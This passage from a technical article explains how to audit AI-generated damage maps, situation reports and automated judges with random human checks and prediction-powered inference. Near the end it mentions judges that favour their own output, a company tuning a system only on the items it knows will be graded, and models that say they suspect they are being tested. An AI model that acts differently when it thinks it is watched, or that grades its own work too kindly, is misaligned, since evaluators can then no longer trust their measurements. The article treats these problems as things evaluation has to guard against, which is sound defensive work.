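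The rules also have to cover unclear evidence. Suppose the team will tolerate a miss rate of 15% and finds 6 misses in 60 checks, which gives an interval of about 5% to 20%. Under a rule like that of Zhang and colleagues, the map stays in use because the lower limit is below 15%. By contrast, the system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) keeps operating normally only while the upper limit is below the tolerated rate. Otherwise it hands cases to people and moves on to stronger measures, such as restoring an older version or retraining, with a minimum wait between retrainings. It was tested on medical slides, everyday images and simulated data, but not on damage maps. Still, the stricter rule makes sense when people use the map to declare homes safe, and the looser one when the map only sets the order of inspections.

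### What two operating services publish

*Product Definition Document (PDD)* (Reimer, Stachl and colleagues, 2025) lists seven quality indicators that the EU's flood service, GFM, reviews every quarter. GFM should be available 99% of the time, deliver 95% of its maps within eight hours and reach a CSI of at least 70%. Automatic checks on each new image catch unreadable files and impossible values, but not dry fields mapped as flooded. If that kind of error begins just after one quarterly assessment, it might not be found until the next one, three months later.

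GFM's exclusion mask removes cells where radar doesn't work. Its advisory flags mark cells, without removing them, where wind can hide a flood by roughening the water or where frozen or very dry soil can look like water. Each cell outside the mask has a flood likelihood between 0 and 100, with 50 as the boundary between dry and flooded. None of the seven indicators covers these likelihoods, so a user would have to check some cells to find out whether a likelihood of 80 means an 80% chance of flooding.

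The quality rules set no consequence for a map that misses the 70% target. Instead, the service is improved through new versions. The Joint Research Centre reports that one processing change raised the CSI by an average of 6.3% in tests during 2024. That change reached users in April 2025. EODC, the company that manages the service, lists smaller changes in its public change log. Since November 2024, GFM has also produced a map when only one of its three algorithms has valid input. This avoids gaps, but in those cases no second algorithm confirms the result.

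HASTE's reports give error rates for individual disasters. After Hurricane Melissa in 2025, Robinson and colleagues estimated a precision of 82% for Black River in Jamaica and 71% for Montego Bay. They estimated that 31,000 buildings in Black River were damaged, with a 95% interval of 26,000 to 37,000. But people labeled the validation samples from images, so damage that can't be seen from above is missing from both the map and the check.

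The lab also mapped Toamasina in Madagascar twice after a cyclone. The share of damaged buildings was 55% in February 2026 and 43% in March, when the images covered a smaller area. Over the same weeks, the share of damaged buildings that the map found fell from 97% to 83%, and its precision rose from 79% to 87%. Those changes alone would cut the number of flagged buildings by 22%, even if no buildings had been repaired. Robinson and colleagues list repairs, cleanup, changed visibility and model disagreement as possible explanations. Inspecting the same random sample of buildings on both dates would have separated the repairs from the drift.

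## Checking written assessments and automated judges

A damage map is a list of buildings, so drawing a random sample from it is easy. Language models now also write prose situation reports and grade the output of other AI systems. The same methods work for these reports and grades, but someone first has to decide what counts as one item.

### Splitting a report into claims

"The river bridge is closed and 300 families are cut off" is one sentence but two claims, and either could be false without the other. Checking such a text takes five steps:

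1. Split it into claims that can each be true or false on their own, and note the place, time and cited source of each.
2. Give each claim a weight for how much harm a mistake would do.
3. Draw claims at random, with higher inclusion probabilities for those with larger weights.
4. Trace each drawn claim to its source and record whether the source supports it.
5. Calculate the error rate from the results and the inclusion probabilities.

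An AI can split a written assessment into a list of claims, but people should compare a few random passages with the list, because a claim missing from it can't be selected for checking.

Suppose an AI's daily reports on the invented district contain 2,000 claims after two weeks. A mistake in any one of 200 claims, such as whether a road is open or a school is safe to sleep in, would do about ten times as much harm as a mistake in one of the other 1,800. If those 200 claims each have a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1, the two groups have total weights of 2,000 and 1,800, which add up to 3,800. Because the group totals are similar, Neyman allocation divides 200 checks about equally between the groups if their error rates are also similar.

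If 12 of the 100 checked high-stakes claims and 4 of the 100 checked ordinary claims are false, then about 4.8% of all claims are false. Weighted by harm, the figure is (2,000 × 12% + 1,800 × 4%) / 3,800, or 8.2%, give or take 3 points. The 100 unchecked high-stakes claims probably include another 12 false ones, so staff should check each one before acting on it.

### Supported claims and true claims

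*A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a check of this kind, done without the weights. The system read 1,117 documents about 13 disasters and conflicts, wrote questions about each event and answered them with citations. The researchers drew ten answers at random from each event, and annotators compared 983 claims with the cited passages.

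The citations fully supported 76.4% of the claims and partly supported another 5.9%. That leaves almost 18% of the claims unsupported, although the paper's text gives 13.4%. The researchers classed 3.0% of the citations as hallucinations, meaning the system had made up the content. The average answer made between seven and eight claims, and nearly two of them lacked full support.

Claims from the same answer tend to share errors, so 983 claims from 130 answers provide less information than 983 separately drawn ones. With a correlation of 0.1 within answers, they would be equivalent to about 590 separately drawn claims, and the 95% interval around 76.4% would be ±3.4 points instead of ±2.7.

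A claim can also match its source and still be false. If the AI reports 4,000 severely damaged buildings in the district and cites the damage map, an annotator will mark the claim as fully supported, although the true number is 4,600. Sources from the first days of a disaster are especially unreliable. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) describes early claims as often "fragmented, exaggerated, or contradictory".

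Reviewers should therefore treat a source's support for a claim as another proxy for the claim's truth. A team could trace 200 claims to their sources, which takes minutes per claim, and verify a random 40 of them on the ground. It could then estimate the share of true claims by adjusting the share supported among all 200 by the difference between the supported and true shares among the 40.

### Events that the report leaves out

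Even if the team checks every claim in the report, it will not discover that the report omits a cut-off village, because an event that the AI left out produces no claim to check. Similarly, inspecting flagged buildings finds none of the 1,600 that the AI missed.

To measure omissions, the team needs a sample of events that doesn't come from the AI's reports. The district's 20 neighbourhoods and 14 days make 280 neighbourhood-days. The team could draw 40 of these at random, ask people there what happened, and list the events that a good report should include. If the AI's reports include 45 of 60 listed events, they cover about 75% of such events. If they describe 300 real events, the district had about 300 / 0.75 = 400, and about 100 are missing from the reports. With only 60 events in the sample, the total could be from about 350 to 470, and the range is wider if events cluster in a few places.

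A log of emergency calls would be a cheaper second list, but it can miss the same places as the report. A village with no phone signal may be missing from both, and the estimated coverage will then be too high.

In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) measured how large such omissions can be. Two DeepSeek language models wrote daily reports on five past disasters, basing each report on up to 400 of that day's Twitter posts. Kumar compared 261 of these drafts with 121 reports by the UN and other humanitarian organisations. Automated judges scored how well each report covered 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, shelter and funding.

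By this measure the drafts looked as good as the professional reports. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.827 out of 1 with one judge, compared with 0.821 for the professionals. (The difference was well within the margin of error, and the other three judges put the professionals ahead.) But the numbers in the drafts were very different from the official ones:

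| | Cyclone Idai | Hurricane Irma | Hurricane Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures that the drafts contained | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Official casualty figures that the drafts contained | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Figures in the drafts that matched a number in the day's posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |

The models mostly repeated numbers they had been given. Kumar hand-checked 25 of the matches between drafts and posts, and 24 were real. These drafts would therefore have scored well on a check that traced claims to their sources, even though they lacked about nine tenths of the official figures.

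Most of those figures were not in the posts. A search for exact numbers found 14 to 20% of them, but only 4 of 25 sampled matches were real, because the same number often referred to something else. The search also missed 5 of 50 figures that it listed as absent. Correcting for both kinds of error puts the share actually in the posts at about 11%, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 20%. A better model could not have recovered the rest from the same posts. A larger collection might have contained more, since Kumar's dataset of about 77,000 English-language tweets was selected from some 24 million.

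### The automated judge as a proxy

An automated judge is a language model that grades an AI system's output, for example by deciding whether a summary is accurate. Its grades are AI estimates, like the flags on a damage map, and a person's grades serve as the ground-truth checks, like the inspections. The difference estimator works as before.

Say a judge passes 8,500 of 10,000 summaries, or 85%. People grade a random 200 and find that the judge wrongly passed 20 and wrongly failed 6. The average residual is (6 − 20) / 200, or −7 points, so the corrected pass rate is 78%. The 95% interval is ±5.7 points with the human grades alone. Adding the judge's grades with the best weight narrows it to ±4.6 points, about what 300 human grades alone would give.

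*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human grades needed by more than half. At best, 200 human grades with a correction give the same precision as 400 without one. Anyone evaluating the most capable model available will face this limit, because no more capable judge exists.

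A judge's errors can also differ between the groups of texts it compares. Kumar graded 100 items, half from professional reports and half from AI drafts, without seeing the judges' grades. The four judges agreed with Kumar's grades on 79 to 91% of the items. For one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.76 on the professional reports but 0.47 on the AI drafts.

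Length caused another difference, because the judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report and 56 of 100 professional reports on the three main disasters were longer. When Kumar had a judge read 12 of these in full, their average score rose by 0.056, about nine times the AI's lead of 0.006 for Cyclone Idai. A comparison of two systems therefore needs a separate correction for each system, as in the example of essays from a writing course.

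### Asking the judge how sure it is

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) used a model's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label. GPT-4o labelled every text and gave the probability that each label was right. As human labels came in, a second model was trained to predict the size of GPT-4o's errors from its stated confidence. These predictions determined each text's chance of being selected, as in active inference. Because the second model learns from actual errors, GPT-4o's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, as long as they help predict where it is wrong.

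The researchers tested the method on 5,480 online requests, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles. People had already labelled all of these, so the true answers were known. With 500 human labels, the effective sample size changed as follows:

| Quantity estimated | Labels chosen by confidence | Labels chosen uniformly, AI at full weight | AI-only intervals that contained the truth (target 90%) |
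|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and a headline's stance | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% | 90% |

The headlines dataset shows why a proxy shouldn't be judged by its overall agreement with people. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels more on this dataset than on the other two, but its labels alone gave a link in the wrong direction and intervals that never contained the true value.

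The table may overstate the benefit of choosing by confidence, because the two methods also differ in how they weight the AI labels. Gligorić and colleagues tuned the weight in their own method but fixed it at 1 in the uniform one. Giving a weak AI's labels full weight can be worse than ignoring them, which would explain the two losses. For right-leaning articles, choosing by confidence gained almost nothing. Uniform sampling also did about as well in Sfyraki and Wang's test on a post-election survey. An evaluator with a few hundred labels should therefore tune the weight first and treat choosing by confidence as optional.

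### Many comparisons with few labels each

Evaluators often need many averages, such as one for each language, topic or pair of models, but can collect only a few dozen human labels for each, which makes the correction very noisy. Two methods from 2026 reduce the noise in each average by also using the labels collected for the others.

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, studied whether chatbots change the substance of their answers about the 2024 US election when users mention their race or party. They made 72 comparisons, each with 186 pairs of answers. Five people rated how similar in meaning the answers were in 40 pairs drawn from each comparison, giving 14,400 ratings. GPT-5 mini rated all 186 pairs in each comparison.

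For each comparison, the method uses the human labels from the other 71 comparisons to fit a curve that converts the AI's ratings into the ratings people would give. It applies the curve to all 186 pairs in the comparison, then corrects the average using the residuals from the comparison's own 40 labelled pairs. If people and the AI disagree in an unusual way in one comparison, the curve helps less, but the correction still removes the bias.

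Emmenegger and colleagues also proved that if the analyst already tunes the weight of the AI's ratings, borrowing can help only when the curve is not a straight line. A straight line only stretches or shifts the ratings, which leaves their correlation with the human ratings unchanged.

For example, suppose a judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and people approve 10%, 20% and 90% of the answers with those scores. The raw scores explain 44% of the variation in the human grades, so 40 human labels combined with the judge's scores give as precise an estimate as 72 labels alone. Replacing each score with its approval rate raises the 44% to 53%, and the 72 labels to 85. This gain of 13 labels is useful, but much smaller than the gain of 32 from using the raw scores.

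In a test where GPT-5 mini's ratings stood in for human ratings, the method had the smallest errors and shortest intervals of the methods compared. With very few labels, however, tuning the weight made every method's intervals too short, so the researchers fixed it at 1 for the real human labels. The borrowed curve again gave shorter intervals than ordinary PPI, but even a straight line can shorten intervals when the weight is fixed, so part of the gain may come from simple rescaling. The researchers could not test coverage on the real labels because people had labelled only 40 pairs in each set of 186.

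Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, borrow something else, namely how large the judge's bias usually is. Ordinary PPI subtracts the whole estimated bias, even when that estimate is mostly noise. Their method subtracts only a part:

part of the estimated bias to subtract = *A* / (*A* + τ²).

*A* is the variance of the true biases across comparisons, which the method estimates from all the comparisons together, and τ² is the sampling variance of one estimated bias. If the biases are typically about 3 points and 40 labels measure each one with a standard error of 7 points, the method removes 9 / (9 + 49), or 16%, of each estimated bias. If the judge appears 10 points too generous on the labelled items, the method lowers its average by only 1.6 points. The standard error from the correction falls from 7 points to 2.8. Small-area estimation uses the same formula to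 pull the results themselves towards a prediction, whereas this method makes no assumption about how similar the results are.

Ling and colleagues tried it on 298 pairs of chatbots from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They hid 80% of the votes and used an AI model to predict them, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Method | Average interval compared with human votes alone | Intervals that missed the true value (target 10%) |
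|---|---|---|
| AI predictions, uncorrected | – | 65% |
| Partial correction, normally distributed biases | 25% shorter | 11% |
| Partial correction, no assumed shape for the biases | 29% shorter | 15% |

Shortening an interval by 25% would otherwise take about 78% more votes. Ordinary PPI with a tuned weight shortened the intervals by only about 3%, so almost all of the gain came from the other comparisons. For the average ratings of 200 food products, where the AI was a better proxy, partial correction made the intervals 48% shorter than those from human ratings alone and 17% shorter than those from tuned PPI.

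The drawback is that coverage holds only on average over all the comparisons, not for each one. If the judge overrates one chatbot by 20 points and is nearly right about the rest, the method will treat most of that error as noise. This is acceptable for a table of 298 results, but a comparison needs enough labels for a full correction before anyone bases a decision on it alone.

### Judges that share errors with the systems they grade

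An AI judge may miss a mistake in another model's work because it would have made the same one. This is most likely with work that models don't yet do well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A judge may also prefer its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), whom Kumar cites, found that language models can recognise their own output and favour it when they grade.

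An error that the judge shares with the model it grades does not bias the corrected average, because the people who grade the random sample can still see the mistake. It does make the judge less useful, since its grades follow the human ones less closely. Without correction, a shared error can also put models in the wrong order. If a judge passes 90% of its own model's answers and 84% of a rival's, but people would pass 80% and 84%, the judge ranks its own model first when the rival should be first.

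Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges with openly available weights gave only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that their shared errors were not simply explained by model family, prompt style or training seed. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, an analyst who treats their 1,000 votes as independent observations will report a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

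If people check only the cases where automated judges disagree, they miss the mistakes that all the judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* covers a panel of nine judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, on 1,000 language questions, each answered by 100 people. The judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 29 of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Checking the other 681 would have taken a lot of work and caught about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but it would have missed those 29. A random check of 60 unanimous answers would have found five or six mistakes on average, enough to show that unanimous answers could be wrong.

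More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. Even methods that were given the correct answers closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. The best single judge was about as accurate as the panel on one dataset and 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points more accurate on two others. The money for eight more judges would usually be better spent on human grades.

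### Drawing the sample after the answers exist

The correction assumes that the checked answers resemble the unchecked ones. This can fail if someone knows in advance which answers people will check. Suppose a company learns which 200 of 10,000 questions an evaluator will grade and improves its system on those. The error rate might be 2% on the 200 and 10% on the rest. The evaluator would report about 2%, with a narrow confidence interval, and nothing in the 200 grades would reveal the problem.

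The order of work should therefore be:

1. Let the system produce all its answers, and store them with the model version and the time.
2. Have the judge grade every stored answer.
3. Draw the sample with a random number that nobody knew before the answers were stored.
4. Give the sampled answers to people who can't see the judge's grades.

If the company later updates the system, the evaluator has to draw a new sample. A situation report also needs a new sample if the AI rewrites it after a checker finds a mistake. The rewritten report may be better, but the sampled claims no longer represent it, because those are the claims that were corrected.

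Some 2026 models write that they suspect they are being tested, which makes it harder to infer from staged tests how they behave in real use. An evaluator can avoid staging tests by having people check a random sample of the reports that relief staff received, since the AI wrote those reports before the sample was drawn.
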